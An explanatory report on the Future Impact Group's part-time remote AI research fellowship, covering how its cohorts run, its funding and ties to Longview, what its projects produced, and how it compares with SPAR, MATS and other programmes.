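# The Future Impact Group fellowship: how it works, what its cohorts produced and what has been learned

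## What the fellowship is and how a cohort is run

The Future Impact Group (FIG) is a small organisation that began in Oxford in 2023. It runs a part-time, remote fellowship for people who want to do research on artificial intelligence and its consequences. Each fellow, whom FIG also calls a "research associate", works for twelve weeks on a project proposed and supervised by an established researcher, the "project lead". The projects fall under AI policy, "philosophy for safe AI", and AI sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). The fellows in one round make up a cohort.

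### Who set it up, and why

Suryansh Mehta set up FIG in 2023, and Luke Dawes later became its managing director. In *Our Vision for FIG*, Mehta and Dawes write that most openings for work on the world's most pressing problems are full-time, in person and in a handful of cities, and that newcomers also struggle to decide which problem to work on. They believe many talented people would do such research if they could do it part-time and remotely. They don't estimate how many, but a doctoral student or a civil servant can find eight hours a week far more easily than a year in London or San Francisco.

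FIG's staff list of July 2025 had two people on it, Mehta and Dawes. Mehta, listed as co-founder and president, had moved from research on global health grants to AI safety at about the time ChatGPT came out. He then worked on a textbook about AI risk with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Dawes had taught AI governance to officials from the UN, the EU, the UK government and NATO for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in the subject. Before FIG, Dawes had also been a diplomat at the Australian embassy in Tehran.

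FIG is tied to Oxford by its origins and by the researchers it can call on. On an early website, the group put "Oxford" in front of its name and offered research groups to "top students", preferring postgraduates. Mehta also organised Oxford Philosophy for Safe AI, a set of student research teams whose leads all held posts at the university's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for philosophy and economics. Several of those leads stayed with FIG. In the Spring 2025 round, at least five leads came from that institute and two more from the Oxford Martin School, also a research centre at the university. Fellows can live anywhere. The Winter 2025 round was open to applicants worldwide, according to the grants site andpurpose.world.

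### One round, from proposal to closing event

A round starts with project leads and the work they want help with. For Spring 2025 the Future Impact Group advertised fifteen policy projects, each with a description and usually a note on the ideal candidate and the expected output. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, wanted help measuring economic growth "from an AI perspective". Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation wanted to know what regulators of AI agents could learn from regulators of algorithmic trading. Rob Trager of the Oxford Martin School needed help organising meetings of security scholars. A second list covered philosophy, with topics such as the difference between a threat and an offer, or how to design agents that allow people to shut them down.

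Applicants then apply to particular projects. According to Future Impact Group's *Our Fellowship*, applications opened on 13 February 2025 and closed at the end of 8 March. FIG considered applications as they came in, encouraged people to apply early, and told anyone who needed an extension to ask. In late March, FIG and the project lead both interviewed the candidates they were considering. Decisions came in April, and successful applicants joined an online communications platform, met their teams and began work the same month.

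Entry requirements varied by project. FIG was looking for postgraduates in several fields, people with machine learning experience, specialists in decision theory (the formal study of rational choice), and generalists with a record of good writing. Project leads added their own criteria. A project on how to fund AI safety research had "no hard requirements", while the Center for AI Safety wanted people who had co-authored a conference paper. METR, a non-profit that tests the dangerous capabilities of AI models, asked for several first-author papers at leading conferences or years of experience at a frontier lab, and said that it mainly wanted to hire people full-time.

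During the twelve weeks, FIG provides coworking sessions, help when a project runs into trouble, career guidance, research sprints, guest speakers, and an opening and a closing event. The project lead supervises the research, and how much supervision fellows get varies a good deal. In FIG's Spring 2025 philosophy list, Brad Saad, who works on the moral status of AI systems, planned weekly meetings where group members would report progress and comment on each other's work. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offered mostly written feedback, about once a fortnight, to fellows who would define their own question. Lucius Caviola, who surveys public attitudes to digital minds, asked for people ready to work "autonomously with minimal guidance". Two fellows in the same cohort could therefore have quite different programmes, so an applicant learns more from a project's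 entry than from the description of the fellowship.

The leads also expected different output from the twelve weeks. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher of mind, asked for a literature summary of 8 to 15 pages. Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation over AI risks, hoped for a blog post in the first month and a full paper by the end. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wanted about two policy memos a week, most due within two to seven days of the request. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected to take three to six months to publish a report on how the US executive branch should prepare for very advanced AI, and to finish smaller pieces sooner.

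Some of this looks ambitious for the time available. At 5 to 10 hours a week, a fellow works 60 to 120 hours over twelve weeks, or one and a half to three weeks of full-time work. A paper is possible in that time when the lead has already done the groundwork, but it is a lot to ask of someone starting from nothing. Hammond's project on threats and offers, for example, already had most of its theory and still needed the experiments. Some leads asked for more time. The Center for AI Safety wanted at least 15 hours a week on its technical projects. Hendrycks also wanted essays for a new magazine-style platform, ideally one a fortnight, and expected each to take 20 hours or more, which would fill FIG's maximum of 10 hours a week.

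Not every project kept to the cohort's calendar. Trager and a colleague, Nick Caputo, expected to start work on meetings about open-source AI at the end of February, before applications had closed. Another of Trager's projects, a research agenda for AI risk management, was due for publication in April, the month the fellowship began. Some leads evidently used the round to recruit help for work already under way, and adjusted the default twelve weeks.

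### Whether anyone gets paid

Some fellows are paid. FIG's description of the fellowship mentions no general stipend, and in Spring 2025 pay depended on the project. Google DeepMind paid for Krier's memos. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes its own grants, offered £30 to £50 an hour for short confidential documents about grants and AI policy. Julian Jacobs, also of Google DeepMind, had a project on AI and work that "may be funded". Most other project entries did not mention money, and neither the project lists nor the general description mentions payment for leads.

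Later rounds may have offered more financial support. In an appeal to donors reproduced by Granted AI, a site that indexes grants, Longview describes FIG and MATS, a full-time AI safety fellowship, as supporting fellows for 3 to 12 months "with stipends and management". This is weak evidence that FIG usually pays its fellows, because the description covers both programmes and FIG's ordinary round lasts just under three months.

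### How the design changed

The early Oxford teams already worked much as the fellowship does now. Each had two to five members who spent 5 to 10 hours a week on a short project and met weekly. New projects began every university term. The organisers expected most members, particularly those with relevant expertise, to take on small projects of their own rather than assist the lead. The later rounds include both arrangements.

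FIG's founders say it supported work on topics from digital minds to global health before it settled on AI policy and philosophy for safe AI. In spring 2024 it held a research residency, where Mehta and others presented their work. Most of what FIG has published about the residency is photographs of the talks. By the round with a deadline of 28 September, apparently in 2024, FIG had already narrowed its range considerably. It offered projects in AI policy and philosophy with leads from Google DeepMind, GovAI, METR and several smaller organisations, and invited everyone from students to mid-career professionals to apply. The topics still included suffering risks and "ideological fanaticism", along with AI evaluations and the verification of computing power.

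AI sentience became a separate track during 2025. In the spring it was one of two areas within philosophy for safe AI and already had six leads, including Derek Shiller of the think tank Rethink Priorities, whose team was building a model to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious. *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's main website, lists it as one of three tracks for the Winter 2025 round, which had a deadline of 19 October. The new track covered ethics, welfare and foundational research, while philosophy for safe AI kept technical safety and the philosophical foundations.

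The same listing put the commitment at 8 hours a week or more. Its text is machine-written, but andpurpose.world gives the same figure, and both probably come from FIG's own announcement. The minimum for a round rose from 60 hours to 96. Neither listing gives a reason, but judging by what the spring leads had asked for, a likely reason is that five hours a week was too little for the projects on offer.

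The most recent round with published details departs further from the old pattern, offering work with the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, instead of a long list of project leads. *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, another listing on the same website, had a deadline of 13 February 2026. Applicants could choose a project on insurance and liability for AI, AI-driven concentration of power, or military AI. Each project was to end in an academic-style policy report with Bengio as co-author. The round was still remote and twelve weeks long, but it asked for at least about 10 hours a week, or 120 hours in all, double the minimum of a year before. A strong background in AI was helpful but not necessary, and FIG welcomed people from insurance, economics and defence policy.

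It is unclear whether this round was a one-off or the new format. People whose skills did not match the three projects could register interest in future rounds, which suggests FIG planned to keep running general rounds.

### Funding and the link with Longview

The only grant to FIG whose amount is public came through Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, records that Open Philanthropy recommended $219,133 to "Oxford Future Impact Group" for the research mentorship programme. The grant came under a budget for building up the field of global catastrophic risks and covered AI safety, AI policy "and other areas". Good Ventures does not give the award date or the period the grant was meant to cover, so outsiders cannot use the sum to work out a cost per round or per fellow.

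Longview is the other relevant funder, though no public record shows a grant from it to FIG. In the appeal that Granted AI reproduces, Longview told donors that it knew of about $2.5 million worth of vetted but unfunded work on digital sentience, and it named FIG among the strong opportunities in the field. Such a recommendation may lead other donors to give money that doesn't appear in public records.

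In 2026 FIG took on a formal role in one of Longview's programmes. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 24 July, covered research and applied work on digital minds, another name for the subject of AI sentience. One of its three parts was a set of career development fellowships, which offered a living stipend for a few months to a year to people who want to move into the field. Longview wrote that FIG would "facilitate networking opportunities" for these fellowships and help review the applications. The candidates Longview hoped to hear from included participants in programmes "such as MATS or FIG" who wanted to keep working with the same mentor. A year earlier Longview had offered a very similar scheme with two other funders, but Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience* gave FIG no role and did not mention its fellows.

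According to Longview Philanthropy's *Suryansh Mehta*, FIG's co-founder is also chief of staff of Longview's AI grantmaking programme, where he works on grants, strategy and special projects. Longview lists founding FIG as part of his earlier work and does not say whether he still holds a position at FIG. In Spring 2025 he was both president of FIG and content director at Longview, and he led the FIG project that did paid memo-writing for Longview's donors.

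FIG helps assess funding applications to Longview, where its co-founder holds a senior post, and FIG's own fellows are encouraged to apply. Longview's call contains no rule about how FIG should treat applications from people it has trained. Nothing public suggests that anyone has been treated unfairly, and overlaps like this are hard to avoid in a field whose main bottleneck, by Longview's account, is the small number of people in it. But Longview's praise of FIG as a strong opportunity is weaker evidence because one of Longview's senior staff co-founded the programme.

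## What fellows produced, where they went and what the organisers learned

FIG's organisers do not appear to have published a report on any cohort, so there are no public figures for applicants, fellows or finished projects, and no survey results. Dawes's page of posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists only one title about FIG, a call for applications with a September 2024 deadline. That call is also the organisers' fullest account of what their fellows had achieved.

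### The claims in the 2024 call

Future Impact Group (FIG) said its fellows' work up to then included confidential policy memos, blog posts for think tanks, and joint papers "under consideration at NeurIPS and ICML", two of the largest machine learning conferences. The memos supported meetings with American, European and Chinese cloud compute providers, which rent out the computing power used to train and run AI models. Alumni had received offers from organisations including OpenAI, GovAI and the UK's AI policy team. FIG added that past participants credited the fellowship with research experience, a better idea of how to use their careers to do good, and contacts who led them to other opportunities.

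The papers should be the easiest of these claims to check, but FIG gave no titles or authors. "Under consideration" means only that somebody had submitted them, and both conferences reject most submissions. ICML normally announces its decisions in spring, so any paper sent there should have had a decision by September, but FIG didn't report one. Perhaps the organisers had reused wording from earlier in the year.

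Outsiders can't check the memos. FIG didn't name the organisation that held the meetings or report whether the cloud companies did anything differently afterwards, so readers can't tell whether the memos mattered. The claim is plausible, since fellows in the following spring's round could write memos for Google DeepMind and Longview. A good briefing before a meeting with a large cloud company could also easily matter more than a conference paper.

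The offers are hard to interpret because FIG didn't specify whether they were for jobs, internships or places on other fellowships, how many fellows accepted, or the total. Three offers would be a remarkable record for a programme about a year old if it had fifteen fellows, but an ordinary one if it had a hundred and fifty. FIG also recruited people who were already well qualified, and some would have found research work anyway.

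Offers from GovAI are hard to interpret because its researchers also led FIG projects. A researcher who has supervised someone for twelve weeks knows far more about that person than an interview panel does, so an offer may well mean that the fellowship worked as intended. It may also mean that the project lead picked someone GovAI would have wanted anyway. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what happened to similar applicants whom FIG rejected, and FIG has published nothing about them.

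### What the Spring 2025 projects were meant to produce

The Spring 2025 round is easier to examine, because most of Future Impact Group's (FIG's) project descriptions include a planned output. The descriptions name the project leads but not the fellows, because FIG wrote them to attract applicants. An outsider trying to identify fellows therefore has to check the leads' later publications for unfamiliar names among the authors or in the acknowledgements. FIG's other pages are little help. The page Mehta and Dawes wrote about their aims names only one participant, Yuqi Liang, in the caption to a photograph of him presenting work on global priorities.

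A fellow's chance of being named on a paper depends on what the project lead wanted. Lewis Hammond planned a paper defining "cooperative intelligence", the ability to work well with others. His model was Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence, which scores an agent on how well it does across a vast range of environments. Hammond already had a definition, and the fellow would survey earlier ones from game theory, psychology, evolutionary theory and other fields and show how they related to his. The fellow would also become one of the paper's primary authors, so their name should be on it if it exists.

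Deric Cheng of the think tank Convergence Analysis was more ambitious. He wanted each fellow to publish a paper independently, with light guidance, on one economic policy for a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do). He expected the collected papers to "immediately become the seminal work" in the area, which seems a lot to expect from part-time researchers in about twelve weeks.

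Blog posts were a more common aim, and a search limited to journals and conferences would miss most of them. Anton Korinek wanted one that would set indicators of the AI economy beside the usual measures of growth. The researcher listed as Mauricio B planned another on what the study of scientific progress can teach funders of AI safety, for instance how ordinary research grants compare with a promise to buy a technology once someone has invented it. Elliott Thornley, who works on decision theory at the Global Priorities Institute, told applicants to aim first for a blog post and perhaps co-author a paper with him later.

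On some of the policy projects, even a very useful fellow might leave little public record. Eli Lifland's report on the US executive branch had room for fellows to each take on a narrower question, such as how the government could use its contracts with AI companies to steer them. Three months of research might end up as a few pages in someone else's report. Markus Anderljung wanted a fellow to find out whether companies were releasing AI models later in the UK and EU than in the US, or not at all. The fellow would establish the release dates, weigh explanations ranging from legal hurdles to strategic lobbying, and recommend what regulators should do. He left the form of the output to the fellow, so an outsider doesn't know whether to look for a paper, a dataset or a private briefing.

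Rob Trager and Nick Caputo's project on open-source AI mainly involved organising meetings. They planned one online and then one in person with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Fellows would review the literature, write memos for participants, summarise the discussions and help with logistics. Trager and Caputo thought the meetings would probably become a regular event if they went well. A second year of meetings would therefore be better evidence of success than a publication, though it would show little about what each fellow contributed.

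### Why a missing credit proves little

Some leads told applicants in advance that the work would stay private. Fellows working with Suryansh Mehta wrote confidential memos for Longview's donors, but could list the work on their CVs and ask for reference letters. Fellows working with Séb Krier wrote memos for Google DeepMind that answered his questions, such as how a given jurisdiction regulates government purchases of AI. Such memos can give the project lead what they need without being published.

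Others were wary of publishing for safety reasons. Future Impact Group's philosophy list included a project, led by Chi Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, on making AI systems better at reasoning about decision theory. They might begin by collecting critiques of philosophical arguments, most of them deliberately flawed, and labelling each as good or bad to train an AI system to tell the two apart. A similar project of theirs had taken several months. The leads warned that they might publish only to a limited extent, partly because the work overlapped with research that makes AI more capable in general. They added that a benchmark becomes less useful once it is public, presumably because later models can train on the answers.

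Patrick Butlin's fellows could do everything he asked and still not be named as authors. On one project, they would summarise literature for his research, and he offered co-authorship only for exceptional work. On another, they would propose experiments on what AI systems prefer and whether those preferences are stable. The proposals would contribute to a paper on open questions about AI welfare, and promising ones might get their own team and funding, so other people could end up running an experiment that a fellow had proposed.

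So a name may be missing even though the work was good. It could also be missing because the project was abandoned or never found a fellow, since FIG published a list of openings but not of the projects that went ahead.

### One project with a published result

The Digital Consciousness Model, which Derek Shiller offered in the AI sentience part of the list, has a clearer history than most. Rethink Priorities (2024) announced in a November research agenda that it was already working on a model of how probable consciousness is in current AI systems. The Future Impact Group round that included the project did not begin until April 2025. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, describes how the model works and what it implied for several kinds of system.

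The inputs are 206 "indicators", properties that are close to observable, such as whether a system consists mainly of carbon compounds, whether it represents itself differently from other things, and how well it solves a set of abstract visual puzzles. Experts estimated how likely each system was to have each property, except where the answer was obvious and the team filled it in. The indicators are evidence for 70 subfeatures, and through them for 20 broader features such as intelligence, self-modelling and similarity to living things.

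Theories of consciousness disagree about which of these features matter, so the team included thirteen "stances". Some were scientific theories and others were informal attitudes, such as the view that a system that seems like a person is probably conscious. For each stance, the team started with a prior probability that the system is conscious and raised or lowered it according to the indicators. It then averaged the thirteen results, giving more weight to the stances that experts found more plausible. The weights came from a small pilot survey, for which the team approached around thirty specialists in philosophy of mind and cognitive science.

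On balance, the evidence counted against consciousness in 2024's large language models, though not decisively, and under some stances it counted in favour. The case against ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, was much stronger. The evidence for consciousness was strong in chickens and very strong in humans. Shiller and colleagues urged particular caution about the probabilities themselves, and the language models they assessed are now two years old. *The Economist* used the same model and indicators, with newer data, for a briefing in August 2026, giving the work an unusually large readership for a project on FIG's list.

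It is unclear how much FIG fellows contributed to this. Shiller had asked for people to compare the cognitive capacities of AI systems, humans and animals, study faculties such as attention and learning, and design tests for them. A model that compares chatbots with chickens needs this kind of work. He also wanted fellows to write up existing research and review colleagues' drafts, which would not be visible in the final paper. Four of the six authors were at Rethink Priorities, one was at the University of Barcelona and one was at the Co-Sentience Initiative. None listed FIG as an affiliation, but part-time fellows would probably list their university or employer anyway.

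Even if a fellow contributed a lot, the project was under way before FIG advertised it, and Rethink Priorities would very likely have published something similar without the fellowship. At most, FIG helped the paper come out sooner or made it better. It is also easy to check a round's output too early. A twelve-week round that began in April would have ended in July, about six months before the results appeared.

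### Where fellows went

Several Spring 2025 leads were openly looking for people who could stay on after the fellowship. METR mainly wanted full-time staff. Mehta's memo-writing project for Longview could continue indefinitely and might lead to a full-time role for a fellow who fitted well. Butlin said further work with him and others might be possible in the second half of 2025. These fellowships were partly long job trials, so it would be unsurprising if fellows joined their lead's organisation, but FIG has not published how many did.

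One team in FIG's AI sentience work is led by Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, and includes collaborators at the university's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. It started with three projects. The first would adapt the principles of human and animal research ethics to digital minds, so that researchers and institutions have guidance before anyone can be confident whether such minds exist. The second was about how to count digital minds when several are connected or act as a collective. The third was about whether an AI system without a biological body could still have a body in some meaningful sense. The team planned to produce a report for the public with practical recommendations.

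The fellow responsible for the research ethics project had already published a peer-reviewed article on the moral, political and legal issues that artificially sentient beings would raise, so it would be wrong to count them among people who "entered AI sentience research" through FIG. The fellowship could still offer them a supervisor of Sebo's standing, colleagues working on closely related questions, and the chance to write a report for people outside academic philosophy.

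*The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026), a newsletter about digital minds, listed FIG with MATS and SPAR (a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with mentors) in a passage on the significant expansion of research training in the field. This is outside confirmation that FIG was active in early 2026, but it does not show what happened to fellows afterwards.

### What the organisers changed

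Mehta and Dawes have not published a list of lessons, so readers have to infer them from changes to the fellowship. The increase in weekly hours and the narrower range of topics look like responses to experience, but could equally reflect what project leads asked for or what funders would pay for.

The most suggestive change is in how clearly fellows' output was defined in advance. In Spring 2025 several leads left it vague. Anderljung let the fellow decide, Lucius Caviola called the timeline of his surveys "very uncertain", and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, mentioned only the "potential for a definitive piece" on what alignment researchers mean by human values. In the 2026 round described in *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, the output was set from the start as a report co-authored with Bengio, and fellows were to have structured supervision and joint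 sessions with FIG and Mila.

This is roughly the format the organisers would have chosen if they had concluded that open-ended projects too often fade out. Fellows know from the first week what they are writing, and a report with Bengio's name on it is easy to find. But fellows have less room to choose their own question, which was much of the appeal of a project like Anderljung's.

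## How FIG compares with SPAR and similar programmes

SPAR is the closest programme to FIG in form and also lasts about three months, but it is much larger. Its Spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the think tank RAND and universities including Cambridge and MIT. SPAR called this the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to date. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a later round, with a deadline of 18 August 2026, as having the same length and virtual closing event, but doesn't give the number of projects.

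| | FIG | SPAR |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' time | 8 hours a week or more (Winter 2025); about 10 or more (early 2026) | 5 to 20 hours a week |
| Supervisors' time | Varies by project lead | 2 to 10 hours a week |
| Length | 12 weeks | 3 months, with an optional extension |
| Size | 15 policy projects and a separate philosophy list (Spring 2025); 3 projects (early 2026) | More than 130 projects (Spring 2026); no count of mentors |
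| Subjects | AI policy, philosophy for safe AI, AI sentience | Technical AI safety, policy, security, biosecurity, effects on society, AI welfare |
| Admission | FIG and the project lead both interview | Each mentor decides alone |
| Pay | Depends on the project | Unpaid, but projects can apply for expenses |
| Closing event | Yes | Virtual Demo Day with prizes |

A SPAR participant works about 250 hours in a round at the full 20 hours a week, or about 65 at five hours a week. FIG's recent minimum is 96 hours.

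In 2025, *Mentor*, a call for supervisors from Effective Altruism, described SPAR as a volunteer programme. SPAR offers projects up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing power, which matters far more for machine learning experiments than for a philosophy paper. An applicant who needs an income would do better with one of FIG's paid projects, if they can get a place.

FIG's specialities are also less distinctive than they were. SPAR opened its Spring 2026 round to work on AI welfare, and Kairos, which runs SPAR, advertised a project by Larissa Schiavo, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims on whether AI systems should have a wallet. Sebo also leads a FIG team. Sentient Futures runs a ten-week mentored programme that covers artificial sentience and takes 5 to 10 hours a week. Philosophy, particularly decision theory, still seems to be more of a speciality at FIG than at the other programmes.

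### How SPAR chooses people, and how it grew

At SPAR, mentors write their own application questions and accept as many people as they like, including none. This lets the programme grow without a large central staff. FIG interviews candidates alongside the project lead, which gives it a second opinion on each fellow but would be hard for a very small team to do across 130 projects.

SPAR's *Advice for applying* includes admission figures of a kind FIG has never published. In Fall 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, as did 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The most popular project had 249 applicants and the least popular had five. SPAR concludes that people should apply widely, and they probably should, but each extra application seems to help less. If each of a person's applications had the same independent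 chance of success, that chance would be about 5% for someone who sent eight and roughly 9% for someone who sent one or two. Perhaps people who send only one or two choose projects that suit them unusually well.

SPAR began as a project of a student group, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), which ran the first round in spring 2023 and borrowed the name from a programme at Stanford. Twelve researchers mentored 38 of that round's 96 applicants (BASIS, 2023). Berkeley students had an advantage because mentors saw their applications first. Half of them were accepted, compared with about a third of other applicants.

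The organisers acknowledged several problems. They had started planning only a month before term, one of them had expected three to five projects rather than about a dozen, and most of the work fell on one person. They hadn't applied for funding, so they couldn't immediately reimburse participants for computing costs. They also spent little time overseeing projects during the semester, which they said made it harder to notice which ones were going off track.

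Groups at Georgia Tech and Stanford joined for the next round, and SPAR says the first wave of that round had 18 projects. By Spring 2025 SPAR had 46 projects, and by that autumn it had more than 80 and expected to accept over 200 people. It now requires a midterm and a final report from every project. This rule is the obvious remedy for the problems of 2023, although Kairos doesn't link the two, and nobody could keep track of this many projects informally.

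### MATS, a full-time alternative

MATS takes much more of participants' time than FIG and pays them for it. Its Autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London. At 40 hours a week, that is 400 hours, about four times FIG's minimum. MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Participants could also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

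It is also harder to get into. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal directory, repeats an estimate that selective full-time programmes accept 3–10% of applicants and part-time remote ones about 20%. The 20% figure fits SPAR's own numbers.

### What other programmes learned about supervision

The best-documented remote programme is a six-week online fellowship run in 2020 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. It took 27 people from about 300 applicants. The organisers had not been excited about running it remotely and were surprised by how well it went. When asked to compare the fellowship with what they would otherwise have done, participants rated it 8.6 out of 10 on average.

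They also rated each part of the programme from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable). Mentoring scored highest at 1.73, followed by introductions to the institute's researchers at 1.67. A series of talks, which took the organisers a lot of work, scored 1.08. A shared online office scored 0.06, and the organisers thought it had got in the way of better efforts by the participants themselves.

This ranking probably holds for a programme of eight hours a week and, if anything, matters more, because a one-hour talk takes an eighth of a FIG fellow's weekly hours but only a fortieth of a full-time researcher's. FIG offers guest speakers and coworking sessions, and this evidence suggests it would do better to put that effort into introductions.

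In the 2020 fellowship, fifteen of the 27 reported some difficulty with their mental health. Four of those said the fellowship had contributed, in two cases because the work was open-ended and it was unclear what success would look like. The pandemic makes the total of fifteen hard to interpret. The complaint about open-ended work could easily apply to part-time fellows, who have less time to recover from a false start.

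ERA, then the Existential Risk Alliance, tried to address this at its 2023 fellowship in Cambridge by dividing supervision between two people. A mentor advised on the subject, while a research manager, who often knew less about it, helped define the project, set goals and resolve problems that were delaying the work. ERA reported that managers spent an hour a week meeting each fellow and half an hour preparing, and that comments on drafts, career advice and casual conversation could take up to three more hours.

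Fellows mostly liked the arrangement, though some found the managers too junior and others wanted more help setting realistic goals. ERA noted that not everyone had answered its anonymous survey and that critics may have been less likely to respond.

A part-time programme could copy the weekly goals and the early work on defining the project, since both can happen on a video call. But the overhead would be proportionally larger, because an hour and a half of a manager's time is equivalent to less than 4% of a 40-hour week but almost a fifth of an eight-hour one. FIG's project leads have to do much of this work themselves or leave it undone, except where FIG steps in to help a project in trouble. A short call every fortnight to check that the project is on course might be a sensible compromise.

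Other benefits depended on people being in the same building, which a remote programme can't offer even if it arranges calls between fellows. Some ERA fellows valued chance conversations with their managers more than anything else the managers did. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields that study natural intelligence into AI safety, moved its 2024 fellowship to a shared office in London for three months. One fellow told PIBBSS that working there was "definitely an improvement over working from home".

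PIBBSS also surveyed its mentors. Six of eight rated their project's outcome 7 out of 10 or higher, eight of nine were at least somewhat likely to mentor again, and most thought mentoring had been more useful than their typical work. The samples are small, and the fellows were mostly at doctoral level or above and had a whole summer. A mentor whose fellow works eight hours a week gets far less research for each hour of supervision. The 2020 mentors were also less enthusiastic than their fellows, rating the use of their time 7.2 out of 10 on average.

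### Ways of measuring results

Satisfaction scores are easier to collect than other results but less informative, since people who have just been given a mentor and a place in a selective group tend to be pleased. Participants rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 8.9 out of 10 for both the 2020 remote fellowship, which lasted six weeks, and MATS (2023), which was far more intensive.

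#### Alumni surveys

Asking participants later what they are doing is better, provided enough of them answer. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of those who responded, 49% worked or interned on AI alignment or control (making AI systems do what people intend, or keeping them contained if they don't) and another 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

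But only 46% of alumni responded. The 72 respondents imply a total of about 157, of whom about 56 said they worked on alignment. If none of the 85 who did not answer worked on it, the true share is 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them did, it is 141 out of 157, or 90%. In general:

lowest possible share = response rate × share among respondents

highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

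With MATS's numbers, the share working on alignment would be 0.46 × 0.78 = 0.36 if none of the people who did not answer work on it, and 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90 if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely. If they were half as likely as the others to work on alignment, the share would be about 57%, which is still a good result but well below the 78% among those who answered.

MATS has since reported higher numbers. In 2026 it said that it had helped more than 500 researchers, and that of those who finished before 2025, 80% worked directly in AI safety or security and 10% had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. The reliability of the 80% figure depends on how many alumni MATS traced. If it traced everyone, the figure is close to exact, but if it traced half, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

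Even if everyone responded, a survey would not show what MATS caused. When MATS asked its 2023 participants what they might have done that summer otherwise, half chose independent research (they could choose more than one answer). Some of them would presumably be working in the field today without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is weak evidence that the programme made a difference.

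#### Counted career paths

One dataset covers 647 people who took part in nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI's, ERA and PIBBSS, but not FIG or SPAR. Its compiler checked alumni's LinkedIn profiles instead of asking them, and found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship. Among ERA alumni, 20% had. A rough first pass, partly done with AI tools, suggested that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety.

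This method doesn't depend on who answers a survey, but it leaves out alumni who don't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. The compiler estimated that the profiles covered a third to a half of all alumni. Alumni who left the field have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship, so the 80% figure is probably too high.

The compiler thought it inefficient that so many people did a second fellowship. Someone replied that they were like undergraduates who do several internships before graduating, which seems fairer, at least for part-time programmes. SPAR is not one of the nine, but some of their alumni had also taken part in it. Thirteen people had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, as many as between any other pair in the data. Going on to MATS is a success for a programme that introduces people to research.

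FIG does not appear among the strongest links, but this is weak evidence about its fellows because people are less likely to list less competitive programmes. Other comparisons also omit FIG. For example, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) compares the projects on offer at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, but not FIG's.

#### Comparison groups

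The most informative method is to find out what happened to similar people who did not take part. Impact Academy tried this with Future Academy, a free six-month course for 21 students and early-career professionals, built around four in-person weekends and a mentored project. It surveyed the 30 best applicants it had rejected, offering a $20 gift card, and 14 responded.

Impact Academy found that 92% of its fellows had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, as had 71% of rejected applicants. Without the second figure, an evaluator might credit the course with nearly all the changes. The difference is 21 percentage points, and since each of the 14 people accounts for seven points, a few different answers would remove it. Other gaps were larger. Fellows went from an average of 3 useful professional contacts to 17, while the rejected applicants only doubled theirs.

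Even these differences may not be due to the course. Impact Academy had chosen the fellows because they looked more promising, so they might have done better anyway. Sixteen of the 30 rejected applicants did not reply, so their outcomes are unknown. Choosing by lottery among applicants of about equal merit would remove the selection bias, but a programme with a dozen places would need several rounds to learn much from it.

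Impact Academy also scored each fellow's expected contribution before and after the course, and multiplied the change by the share it thought the course had caused. In its example, a fellow who rises from 2 to 10, with 10% of the change due to the course, counts for (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8 points. The total was 22.8 points, and about four fellows accounted for most of it. The course cost $229,726, or around $11,000 per fellow and $10,000 per point. These results depend almost entirely on the share credited to the course, which fellows and organisers had to guess.

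### The argument over part-time programmes

FIG's founders argue that part-time, remote work reaches people who cannot leave a job or relocate. SPAR says it also lets people find out whether research suits them, and many of SPAR's participants have never done any before. BASIS made a similar case in 2023. It thought graduate students with projects ready to start could supervise undergraduates who had finished an introductory course and had no next step.

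A facilitator of BlueDot's technical AI safety course has also argued that beginners should join SPAR or something like it rather than write a first paper alone. A part-time team gives them a mentor who can pick a problem worth solving, colleagues with other skills, and people who will notice if the work stops. The argument is persuasive, but the facilitator also estimates that a typical paper at a leading machine learning conference takes three junior authors 15 to 20 hours a week each for about four months, or roughly 250 to 340 hours per person. A FIG fellow on eight hours a week has 96 hours in total. Literature reviews, policy memos and short philosophical papers fit into that time much better than experiments do.

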